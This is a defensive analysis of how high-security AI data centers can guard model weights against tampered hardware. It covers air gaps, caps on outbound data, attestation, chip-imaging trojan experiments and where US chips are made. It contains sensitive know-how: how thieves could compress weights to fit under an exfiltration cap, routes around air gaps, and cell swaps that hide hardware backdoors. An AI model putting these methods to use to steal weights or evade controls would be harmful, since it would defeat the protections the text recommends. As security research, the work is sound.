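Nobody has publicly confirmed an implant in an AI accelerator. This is only mildly reassuring, because leading accelerators became a major target quite recently and a successful agency would keep quiet. The two confirmed operations stayed secret for years and were revealed by leaks, not by a customer finding something wrong with the hardware.

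### How isolation reduces the need for trust

An air gap removes every network connection between a protected system and the outside world. A tampered network card behind one can still read whatever passes through it, but it has no direct way to contact the attacker. The SolarWinds malware, for example, lay dormant for about two weeks and then contacted the intruders' servers for instructions, which it would not have received behind a working air gap.

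Air gaps are imperfect in practice. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which found that 17 families of malware had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. All 17 probably came from states. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which run automatic tests for leaks, had about 300 unintended communications a year. Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers by sound and radio, though usually very slowly.

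These weaknesses explain why OC5 operations score 4 for access to air-gapped networks. RAND assumed a network where people often plug in USB sticks and similar devices, whereas SL5 allows very little of that. However, tampered hardware makes the attack easier, because an implant is already inside the isolated network when the server arrives, while ordinary malware has to get in before it can send data out.

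A limit on outbound data adds a second barrier. At SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to restrict how much data the protected system sends out, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including hard drives and paper, and several people must approve each removal. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar hardware cap, set by each company, around "weight enclaves", the isolated areas where computers can access the weights directly. The cap is supposed to hold even if nobody notices the theft.

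Capping the rate at which data can leave greatly reduces the number of parts a company has to trust to prevent theft. Even if the accelerators, network cards and management controllers were all compromised, data would leave no faster than the cap allows. Only the devices that enforce the cap need to be trustworthy. They are few and simple, so finding a trustworthy manufacturer for them is much easier than finding one for every chip in a server. A company could buy them from a recommended supplier, examine them closely or even make them itself. It could also connect two from different manufacturers in series.

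The cap works only if nothing can go around it. An implant with its own radio could bypass the cable, which is one reason for the shielded rooms and racks in the SL5 draft. An employee could also carry a drive out of the building. Isolation therefore replaces some trust in suppliers with trust in guards, builders and staff.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. How much the limits interfere depends largely on what the data center does. A monthly limit of 50 gigabytes allows roughly 12 billion tokens of plain text, which should be plenty for a research team that mainly reads results. But a public service with a billion users could send each of them only about eight words a month. RAND would instead run public models inside its proposed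 tamper-resistant device, where the limit does not apply.

Training across several sites is also difficult because Thiergart and colleagues do not allow network links between enclaves at different sites. Staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training impossible. Their cap also assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and they say a company needs other controls if that is not true.

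### How long a theft would take

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can use the whole SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month. Copying the weights would take 20 months. But the thief may not need a full copy. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a version with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size, often still works fairly well, and would take five months to copy.

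RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will do this. It also warns that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, since many models consist of separate sections that handle different inputs. It suggests that companies treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, to be safe.

| What the thief needs to copy | Size | Time at 50 GB a month (SL5) | Time at 5 percent of the weights a year (SL4 example) |
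|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1,000 GB | 20 months | 20 years |
| A copy compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 5 months | 5 years |
| A tenth, as a safety margin | 100 GB | 2 months | 2 years |

Oddly, for a model of this size, the SL5 figure is 12 times looser than the SL4 example. The two would match only for a 12-terabyte model. RAND's levels are cumulative, so the SL4 limit should still apply to network connections at SL5, and most of the 50 gigabytes would have to leave on drives or other physical media that several people had checked. A company that set its network limit at 50 gigabytes a month would be much less secure than RAND intended.

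A real theft would probably take longer than the table suggests, because legitimate data would use some of the allowance. If the thief could use only half, every figure would double. The delay also gives the company time to notice the theft. But Nevo reports an estimate that the SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. At 50 gigabytes a month, that would be more than enough time to copy the compressed weights, though not the full weights.

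Whether a five-month delay is useful depends on what the thief wants. For a rival company or country, newer models may have overtaken the stolen one by then, although Nevo thinks a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Nevo is more worried about someone using a dangerous model to do something terrible, and the existence of a better model elsewhere would hardly matter to that person. A company with that concern needs a tighter cap.

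The SL5 limit protects larger models better. At 50 gigabytes a month, a 10-terabyte model would take more than 16 years to copy in full and over four years in compressed form. If future models became smaller without losing their capabilities, the limit would protect them less.

### What a limit on outbound data leaves exposed

A cap on outbound data protects the weights because they are so large, but it does almost nothing to protect an encryption key, which may be only 256 bits long. A connection running steadily at 50 gigabytes a month could send such a key in less than two thousandths of a second.

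The key is useful only with an encrypted copy of the weights. Companies keep such copies as backups, and the SL5 Task Force expects staff to carry encrypted drives between enclaves. A spy who stole one of those drives and obtained its key would have the whole model and bypass the cap. Confidential computing is meant to keep the key inside the chip, but it depends on the chipmaker being honest.

Research secrets can also be very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that ideas for improving AI can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A few pages explaining one such improvement would fit through almost any cap that still let researchers work.

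However, those pages would probably get out through people rather than hardware. The experts in the same study rated leaks through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Small secrets need more protection than a cap alone, but better staff vetting and limits on who knows what would do more to protect them than buying more trustworthy servers.

Sabotage is a stronger reason for strict sourcing than data theft, because a part that corrupts a training run needs no outbound connection. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, ran on machines with no internet connection. It shows that an air gap alone does not stop sabotage, though a software attack is not evidence about implants in chips.

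An air gap makes sabotage harder to control. The attacker cannot easily see whether it is working or send the compromised part new instructions, and may have to decide before delivery what the part should do and when. It would be hard to time such an attack to ruin one particular training run. But new data and software still have to enter the building, and either could carry a signal to hardware already inside. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to screen incoming data, but admit that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

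The simplest sabotage is to make a part stop working. The failure would be obvious, but if every server contained the part, the whole cluster could stop at once. Chinese-made power or cooling equipment could also be used to shut down the building.

Isolation would make the repairs slower. RAND's SL5 rules do not allow staff to connect outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. This is because attackers sometimes cause a breakdown in the hope that staff will rush to connect repair equipment and open a way in. Staff would have to follow that rule while thousands of expensive accelerators stood idle and managers pressed them to restart the training run.

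## Whether testing can replace a trusted source

Where parts came from would hardly matter if an operator could find every altered part on arrival, but if tests miss some kinds of tampering, the operator has to trust everyone who had a chance to tamper. Porter (2019), then a deputy under secretary of defense, favored testing in *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, arguing that "data—not perimeters" should decide how far the department trusts a chip. RAND's short list of recommended suppliers makes more sense if tests miss a lot of tampering.

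Every test compares the hardware with a reference, such as a specification, a design file or a known-good unit. An attacker can avoid detection by also changing the reference or by making a change the comparison does not cover.

### What each check can find

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the right answers. Chipmakers already test finished units this way to catch defects, and the same tests would expose a crude alteration. But a careful attacker adds a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular input, called a trigger. If the trigger is a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need more than 580 years to try every possibility. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend routine functional tests because they are cheap, but not as a substitute for examining the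 chip itself.

X-rays can image the inside of a sealed package without damaging it. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to securing FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them), recommends 3D X-rays to find anything an attacker has added inside the package. Ordinary X-ray machines cannot show individual transistors. Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray images detailed enough to show them have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

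Electrical tests measure how much power a chip draws or what signals it emits, and compare the result with that of a known good chip. An added circuit uses a little power, but no two chips behave exactly alike, so the effect of changing a few transistors among billions can be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

To see the transistors, a laboratory usually has to destroy the chip. Technicians grind and etch it down to the layer they want, then photograph it with a scanning electron microscope. Software compares the pictures with the design file. This can reveal a hidden circuit even if nobody knows what triggers it. But the inspected chip can't be used afterwards, so the result is only indirect evidence about the chips that go into the servers.

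Firmware is easier to check because copies of a program are identical. Auditors only need to read each version once, as long as they confirm that the file installed on each machine was built from the source code they read. They may find accidental flaws as well as planted ones, but they will not find a circuit hidden in the hardware. They also have to examine the changes in every update.

Formal verification can cover every possible input, including a rare one that triggers a back door. Engineers state a rule, for example that data from protected memory never leaves the chip unencrypted, and use software to prove that the design always obeys it. A back door can survive if it breaks a rule that nobody stated. A related method, equivalence checking, proves that the design software did not change the logic while turning the engineers' code into a layout. Neither method covers what the foundry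 does with the layout.

### Why attestation does not prove that a chip is honest

An operator can run attestation on all its accelerators as often as it likes, but may overestimate what it proves. The manufacturer gives each device a private key that nobody should be able to read out. The operator sends the device a random number. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its firmware, and uses the key to sign the hash together with the random number. The operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the one for the approved firmware. The random number prevents an impostor from replaying an old answer.

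A correct attestation reply shows that a device with the right key reported approved firmware. This helps the operator detect a machine swapped at a warehouse or a genuine machine loaded with altered code. But the hash covers only the code, not the transistors that run it. An attacker at the foundry could add a circuit that copies data from the computing cores, leave the key and firmware alone, and pass attestation every time. An attacker who altered the root of trust could make the device report the approved hash while running something else.

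The NSA's guidance on FPGAs accepts cryptographic identities as sufficient protection against counterfeits only at the lowest of its three assurance levels. At the two higher levels, the guidance also requires physical inspection, because a genuine identity does not rule out a malicious chip inside the package or an addition to the silicon during manufacture.

Attestation does not test the manufacturer's honesty either. The manufacturer issues the keys, signs the firmware and decides which hashes count as approved, so it could approve its own back door. Attestation lets an operator worry less about the freight company, but the operator still has to trust the manufacturer. Even approved code with no back door can be misused. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several authorized operations in a way that sends data out.

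### Experiments with altered chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of destructive imaging. It compared four real chips, from four generations of manufacturing process, with their design files. Engineers name each generation by a length in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean smaller, more crowded transistors.

The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead, making ten changes for each chip. The changes were to logic cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up most of a digital chip. In some places the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a cell, and in others it showed a different type of cell. A second team, which did not know what the changes were or where they had been made, photographed the chips and searched for mismatches with the files. Because the search only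 compares a chip with a file, altering the file instead of the chip should make little difference.

| Process | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

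The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, even though the changes affected only about 0.001 percent of the cells. But all three misses were on the most advanced chip, where the team found only half of the replaced cells. Dirt was partly responsible. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a single speck of dust on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that clean rooms, specialized microscopes and machine learning would prevent such misses.

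Dorschel and colleagues tested that hope on the same pictures. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged many examples of each cell type to remove noise. Their method found all 40 changes. But some cells with different functions have the same pattern of dots, so the method could not tell them apart even with cleaner pictures. They found five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 40 and 90 nm, and none that matched exactly at 65 nm. Most of the closest pairs are logical opposites, where one cell outputs a 1 when the other outputs a 0.

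To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, the researchers designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processors. This back door is always active, so it would become obvious once an ordinary program tried something it had no permission to do. A back door with a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

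The remedy adds very little to a chip's area and power use if the designer applies it before tape-out. When Dorschel and colleagues told their design software to avoid the nine cell types involved in the 28 nm pairs, the chip's area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. An AI company would have to ask for this remedy in its purchase contract, as it would for the features in the SL5 Task Force's draft.

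### Whether imaging would work on AI accelerators

AI accelerators are far larger than these test chips and are made with much finer processes. The processor in Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, covers 814 square millimeters, while Puschner and colleagues examined slightly less than one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip. At their pace, a single microscope running continuously would need about three and a half years to photograph one H100 processor. Several faster microscopes could shorten that greatly, but smaller circuits also need sharper images. Even if an accelerator had only a billion cells, the 28 nm error rate would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

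Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as circuits shrink, but they base this on only one 28 nm cell library, and a chipmaker could prevent it by designing cells that look different. The NSA tells military programs to ask for specialist guidance when a chip is too advanced for current reverse engineering. When a package contains several chips, it wants laboratories to examine all of them and the connections between them. For an accelerator, that would include the memory stacks.

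The inspectors also need something to compare the pictures with, such as the design file, which is one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. The NSA accepts a sample chip directly from the vendor as a substitute. Comparing a delivered chip with the sample could reveal tampering by a distributor or a warehouse worker. But if someone altered the foundry's mask before it printed either chip, both chips would have the same alteration and the comparison would not reveal it.

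Even the military has trouble getting design files. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports that 27 experts from government, industry and academia called the sharing of proprietary data a major barrier. For a military GPS chip, the government required vendors to hand over all design information, but confidentiality agreements and disputes over data rights kept it from getting critical circuit blocks. This limited its ability to rebuild and check the design. In a separate pilot project, two design teams and two foundries delivered what the government asked for.

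An AI company might persuade the chipmaker to let an independent laboratory compare samples with the file under a confidentiality agreement. The company would then have to trust the laboratory, and the NSA treats faked laboratory reports as a real risk. The agency suggests adding known bad parts to the batch to see whether the laboratory finds them, or giving the work to two laboratories.

### How many accelerators to inspect

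Because imaging destroys chips, an operator can inspect only a sample. Suppose that a delivery contains N accelerators, that an attacker has altered K of them, and that the operator picks n at random and never overlooks an altered one. The exact chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the cases here, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

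Chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Each altered accelerator has an n/N chance of being sampled, and the attack stays hidden only if none of the K altered accelerators is sampled. The table applies the formula to 100,000 accelerators. Its labor costs are based on an assumed 40 hours of specialist work per inspection at $100 an hour.

| Altered accelerators | Inspections | Chance of finding at least one | Labor |
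|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 300 | 95 percent | $1.2 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 percent | $4 million |
| 10 | 20,600 | 90 percent | $82 million |

The assumed 40 hours is similar to the microscope time in the 2023 study, so it is probably far too low for a chip hundreds of times larger. Labor is also only part of the expense, because inspection destroys the accelerators. Inspecting 300 would destroy 0.3 percent of the purchase, which a company might accept for the sake of security, but inspecting 20,600 would destroy more than a fifth of it.

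Sampling is therefore likely to find tampering that affects a whole production batch but likely to miss a few machines altered in a warehouse. X-rays and attestation suit the second problem better because an operator can apply them to every unit. At the same wage and one hour of labor per unit, checking all 100,000 would cost $10 million.

Real inspections also miss some altered chips. If each inspection had an independent 50 percent chance of recognizing an altered chip, the operator would need about 600 inspections instead of 300. But the misses may not be independent. If the attacker used look-alike cells, the same inspection method would miss the change every time, and inspecting more chips would not help.

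Even a small chance of discovery can deter an attacker, because one confirmed alteration would expose the method and lead every other customer to search for it. An intelligence agency that had spent years placing someone in a factory might not accept a 10 percent risk of losing that access. The sample has to be random, though, and an insider could arrange for the laboratory to receive only unaltered parts. To prevent this, the NSA suggests automating the selection, or having several independent people select the parts and confirm that those parts reach the laboratory.

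These calculations do not apply if the attacker changed the design itself. Every accelerator would then carry the change and match the design file, so an operator could destroy all 100,000 in testing without finding a mismatch. The NSA treats this as a separate threat because no comparison with a known-good model can expose it. Puschner and colleagues, like Dorschel and colleagues, assumed that the original design was trustworthy. To find a malicious design, someone has to read the design's code or use formal verification.

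### Whether AI makes audits cheaper

Few people can audit firmware or chip designs well, so AI systems could make more auditing practical. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in small firmware programs from real devices. In one case, an agent reported a weakness in Bluetooth encryption because it had found blank and constant keys in the code. When a human operator pressed it to validate the finding, it recognized from the device's behavior that the finding was wrong. The agents were also less effective without reverse-engineering software, and some of the analysis involved more text than they could handle at once.

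*Mjolnir* (2026) uses agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and design code of roots of trust, a target more relevant to AI data centers. Roots of trust are good candidates for AI auditing because they are small compared with a whole accelerator.

This work makes it plausible that audits will become much cheaper, but no one appears to have published a comparison of what a full firmware audit costs with and without AI. Finding some flaws is also easier than establishing that no back door remains.

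The case that AI will make formal verification of hardware cheaper is less direct. AI systems have become very good at writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and some of that skill should carry over to hardware. But engineers still need the design code and must decide which properties to prove. For example, a proof that nobody can read protected memory through one connection does not cover a second connection that the engineers forgot to list.

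Attackers can use the same agents to search for accidental flaws. A chipmaker has an advantage because it can give its agents the source code, while an outsider may have only the finished firmware. The chipmaker could also run the audit without showing its code to anyone, which would avoid the dispute over secrecy, but its customers would then have to trust its account of the result.

### Why the Defense Department moved away from trusted foundries

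The US Defense Department has debated testing and trusted sources for years. Under its trusted foundry model, an accredited commercial plant makes custom chips with government oversight, and people with security clearances handle the classified work. Coleman describes the model mainly as a way to keep designs secret. It relies on the plant's normal practices to protect chips from tampering, without verifying that they do.

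The department began to look for an alternative to the accredited plants because they could not make the most advanced chips. Porter wrote that moving from 130 nm to 10 nm improved performance by five to ten times, and that relying on old technology "does not really make us secure at all." Porter's argument is a strong reason to want commercial chips, but it does not show that testing had become good enough to replace a trusted source.

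The new approach, called quantifiable assurance, uses records that chip factories already keep for quality control. For example, an unexpected production delay might mean someone had an opportunity to tamper with a batch. The department told its inspector general that it could not plan the change until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one. In 2022 a congressional committee worried that this standard was impossible to meet and asked for the independent review that Coleman led.

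Coleman's panel concluded that the department needed both approaches, because one relies mainly on trusting people and the other on trusting data. It also objected to the new method's name, because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified". Experts can weigh evidence about a chip but cannot calculate how trustworthy it is.

The imaging experiments look for tampering in the making of masks and wafers, which the panel rated as the least vulnerable stages for the most advanced chips because an attacker would find it extremely difficult to change anything there without detection. The panel considered design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration much riskier, and advised against making the foundry the priority for new spending.

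These ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements, and some of the panelists came from the semiconductor industry. They are still plausible, because foundries monitor their processes closely to avoid ruining expensive wafers. If the panel was right, an AI company should prioritize design reviews, firmware audits and packaging checks over photographing transistors. Moving wafer production out of Taiwan would then reduce the risk of tampering less than many people expect, though it could still protect the chip supply from a war or blockade.

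The pilot project tried quantifiable assurance on three chips from 12 and 16 nm processes, at the lowest of the three assurance levels. Reviewers found previously undetected inconsistencies and vulnerabilities. But companies prepared much of the data by hand and in different formats, and the amount of data made analysis daunting. The project did not test packaging, which the panel considered one of the riskiest stages.

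The Defense Department still requires military programs to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, according to Rambus, which sells chip security technology. The NSA recommends further checks for any stage that takes place outside the accredited system. On August 25, 2026, it released two reports on custom chips. They cover 18 categories of threat, including design requirements, design software and licensed circuit blocks, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The NSA has published guidance for FPGAs at all three assurance levels, but for custom chips only at the lowest, as its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* shows.

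An AI company could use many of those checks, but the new guidance was not written for AI accelerators. Rambus reports that the guidance leaves out firmware and mainly covers packages containing a single chip, whereas an accelerator's package also holds memory.

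## Whether enough trusted hardware can be had in time

Tests cannot fully replace a trusted source, so a high-security data center needs trustworthy suppliers that can deliver on time. Skeptics believe that AI companies buy too much hardware too quickly for any vetted supply chain to keep up. Supporters reply that only part of the hardware needs to come from trusted sources, and that suppliers will provide it if customers order early enough. The strength of both arguments depends on the size of the site and how strict the rules on hardware origin are.

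### How much hardware a site needs

Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 accelerators in one rack. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts and the whole site uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers, mainly because of cooling, a 1-gigawatt site would hold about 6,400 racks and 460,000 accelerators. A 10-megawatt pilot would hold about 64 racks and 4,600 accelerators. These numbers fall as racks draw more power. At 200 kilowatts per rack, the larger site would hold about 4,200 racks and 300,000 accelerators.

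In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, chief executive Jensen Huang says that one of these systems has 1.5 million parts and costs $4 million. Each accelerator board carries two accelerators, each with eight stacks of memory. The table also includes a rough estimate of the silicon wafers needed. A Blackwell accelerator uses two large chips, and a wafer has room for about 60 of these chips. If a third of them are defective, one wafer yields about 20 accelerators.

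| | 10-megawatt pilot | 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 64 | 6,400 |
| Accelerators | 4,600 | 460,000 |
| Accelerator boards | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| Memory stacks | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| Wafers for the accelerators | 230 | 23,000 |
| Individual parts | 96 million | 9.6 billion |
| Price of the racks | $256 million | $25.6 billion |

IAPS reports that companies already develop and run leading models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so the larger site is not an extreme case.

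Vetting a memory maker takes about the same effort whether a data center needs 37,000 stacks or 3.7 million. Inspecting the deliveries and finding a factory with enough spare capacity take far more work for the larger site.

### Where companies make the hardware

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's accelerators, has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan. Its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025 (Nvidia, *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*). According to Nvidia, the plant was making these wafers in volume by August 2026.

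When TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. At that rate, the factory could make the wafers for a 1-gigawatt site in about five weeks if it made nothing else. It also supplies other customers, including Apple, so it would take longer. But for Blackwell accelerators, American wafer production is no longer the main obstacle.

Fabrication is still an obstacle for newer chips. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process, but TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometer chips. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC will use the 3-nanometer process in its second Arizona factory. In October 2026, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that this second factory was installing equipment and would begin production in the third quarter of 2027. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the call, also reports that Wei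 plans 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas over the next few years. About 70 percent of the new plants would therefore be in Taiwan.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips beside the processor, comes mainly from South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung make it. The third major producer, Micron, is American but has made this memory mostly in Japan and Taiwan. SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would package memory stacks in Indiana from 2028, using chips from South Korea. Micron said in 2025 that its new factory in Idaho would begin producing memory in 2027.

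TSMC does most of the packaging for leading accelerators in Taiwan, so wafers made in Phoenix have to be shipped there for packaging, and the finished accelerators shipped back. Amkor, an American packaging company, was still building its plant in Peoria, Arizona, in July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Building in America, for America*. TSMC was applying for a permit for its own Arizona packaging plant in January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported.

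Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but Nvidia designed Blackwell for TSMC's packaging method, so using Intel's would require redesigning the chip. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors he believed no other company could mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's largest. He has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's continued reliance on TSMC makes his claim plausible.

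The International Energy Agency reported in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centers. Packaging and memory are also the two stages that the United States lacks for leading accelerators. Both are scarce even for buyers who accept hardware from anywhere, so a buyer with an origin rule would be competing for a small part of an already inadequate supply.

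Server assembly has been easier to move because it needs less specialized equipment. Taiwanese contract manufacturers do much of it, at plants in Taiwan, China, Mexico and Texas. The largest, Foxconn (Hon Hai), was expanding AI server production in the United States and Mexico in August 2026, according to *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* (Tu, 2026). The company wants to build half of the world's AI servers, but *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its manufacturing is fully booked through 2028.

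Network equipment comes from more places. TSMC makes many of the main switch chips in Taiwan, while contract manufacturers assemble switches in countries such as Malaysia, Thailand and Mexico. The switches also need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the fibers between racks. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers of these modules. Both also have factories in Thailand, so a module from a Chinese company may have been assembled outside China.

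### Which stage fails under each test

The table applies three possible origin rules to a 1-gigawatt site in December 2026. "Allied" here means the United States, its defense-treaty partners, and Taiwan, which has no such treaty but which most proposals would presumably include.

| Stage | No step in an adversary country | Allied countries only | United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Passes | Passes | Passes for Blackwell, fails for 3-nanometer chips until 2027 |
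| High-bandwidth memory | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Packaging | Passes | Passes only if Taiwan counts | Fails |
| Server assembly | Passes outside China, but many circuit boards and passive parts come from China | Passes in Taiwan and Texas, fails in Mexico | Passes in part |
| Network equipment | Fails at this scale | Fails at this scale | Fails |

If the rule only excludes adversary countries, network equipment is the first category to run short. A buyer can get wafers, memory, packaging and final assembly without using China, but it would be much harder to buy enough optical modules for 6,400 racks without the largest Chinese makers. A rule that only restricted where parts are made would be easier to meet, because it would allow modules from the Chinese companies' factories in Thailand, but it would leave the buyer dependent on firms that Chinese intelligence can give orders to.

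A rule limiting suppliers to allied countries raises the same problem with optical modules, and it also excludes plants in Malaysia and Mexico. If Taiwan doesn't count as an ally, packaging runs short before optical modules do, and the loss is far more serious. Wafers from Arizona could replace some of Taiwan's, and TSMC is also expanding 3-nanometer production in Japan, according to Focus Taiwan. But packaging plants outside Taiwan could not handle nearly as many of these accelerators.

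Europe adds some assembly capacity that would meet the trusted-supply requirements. In June 2026 Foxconn signed a €120 million European manufacturing deal with Bull, a computer maker owned by the French state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner Hon Hai's sales climb 52%*). That is enough to equip an assembly line but far too little for an advanced chip factory.

Memory is furthest from meeting a rule that every stage of production take place in the United States, because the planned Indiana plant would still use South Korean chips. Packaging doesn't meet the rule either, but Amkor's plant is under construction, and Nvidia signed a $1.5 billion packaging deal with the company in July 2026.

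Making the site smaller helps with only some of these problems. A 10-megawatt pilot could probably meet the rule against adversary countries, because a buyer needs far fewer optical modules for 64 racks and can pay extra for them. But both a pilot and a large site fail the American test, because the factory needed to make their memory stacks (37,000 for the pilot and 3.7 million for the large site) does not yet exist.

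### What companies moved in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners. The figure is an upper limit on future production, and it includes output from plants that did not yet exist. Nvidia's map of supplier sites in 43 states also combines factories that are running with others that are under construction or only announced.

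The clearest new output in server manufacturing is in Fort Worth, where Wistron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, opened a $700 million plant on July 21, 2026. The plant was already mass-producing GB300 boards. *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts the working factory with a "memorandum of understanding". According to *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026), the Fort Worth plant was the first American mass-production plant opened by any of Nvidia's contract manufacturers.

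Nvidia says the plant will reach tens of thousands of boards a month in 2026. At 20,000 a month, it could make the boards for a 10-megawatt pilot in under four days and those for a 1-gigawatt site in just under a year. At 50,000 a month, the boards for the 1-gigawatt site would take less than five months. A single American plant could supply a large high-security site if Nvidia gave it priority and someone supplied the accelerators. The finished boards would still have to be assembled into servers and racks.

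Wiwynn, another Taiwanese server maker, opened a factory in Socorro, Texas, in September as part of a $1.6 billion manufacturing hub. *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) reports that strong demand for AI infrastructure was leading cloud companies and their suppliers to produce more in North America. An opening ceremony is better evidence than a plan, but it does not show how many servers the plant is shipping.

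Other projects were further from completion. In August 2026, Nvidia said Foxconn was still building its Houston factory for parts of the GB300 system. On December 1, Nvidia announced that Foxconn would also build complete, containerized AI computing units in Houston and test them before shipping. Delivery is expected in early 2027, according to *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Foxconn should also finish a $72 million expansion of its Houston production for Apple around then, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026).

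Eight Taiwanese manufacturers had disclosed about $2.9 billion in Texas factory purchases and investment plans since January 2024, according to *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026). That was nearly half of their commitments to factory sites across the United States, but only about a ninth of the price of the racks in one 1-gigawatt site, which suggests that assembly plants are cheap compared with the equipment that passes through them.

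Cloud companies have also tried to reduce their reliance on China. Nikkei Asia reported in October 2025 that Microsoft wanted to make most of its new servers and their parts outside China starting in 2026. AI developers have publicly done less. OpenAI and Foxconn agreed in November 2025 to design data center equipment together and prepare to make it in the United States, but the agreement did not commit OpenAI to buying any of it.

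Lee (2026), in *Wistron chairman says US manufacturing is unavoidable*, attributes these moves to regulatory, labor and tariff pressures, so better protection against espionage is partly a side effect. American inspectors can now visit plants in Texas, but a manufacturer that moved to avoid a tariff has no particular reason to screen its workers or trace its circuit boards.

More plants for network parts would relieve the shortage that appears under the mildest origin rule. Coherent, an American maker of lasers and optical parts, began expanding its factory in Sherman, Texas, in June 2026. Nvidia reports that Lumentum is setting up a plant for optical devices in North Carolina, and that Corning is expanding production of optical connections there and in Texas. These projects should make it easier to avoid Chinese modules, although an American laser can still go into a module that a Chinese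 company assembles.

### How long new supply takes

Moving server assembly takes little more than a year, but moving chip production takes four or five. Most of the times in the table are counted from the project's public announcement, although companies usually begin planning earlier.

| Project | Start | Production or approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wistron's board plant in Fort Worth | April 2025 | July 2026 | 15 months |
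| TSMC's first Arizona factory | May 2020 | Late 2024 | About four and a half years |
| TSMC's second Arizona factory | December 2022 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 | About four and a half years |
| Amkor's Arizona packaging plant | November 2023 | Planned for early 2028, as of 2025 | Just over four years |
| Nvidia's approval of Samsung's 12-layer memory | Early 2024 | September 2025, according to press reports | About a year and a half |

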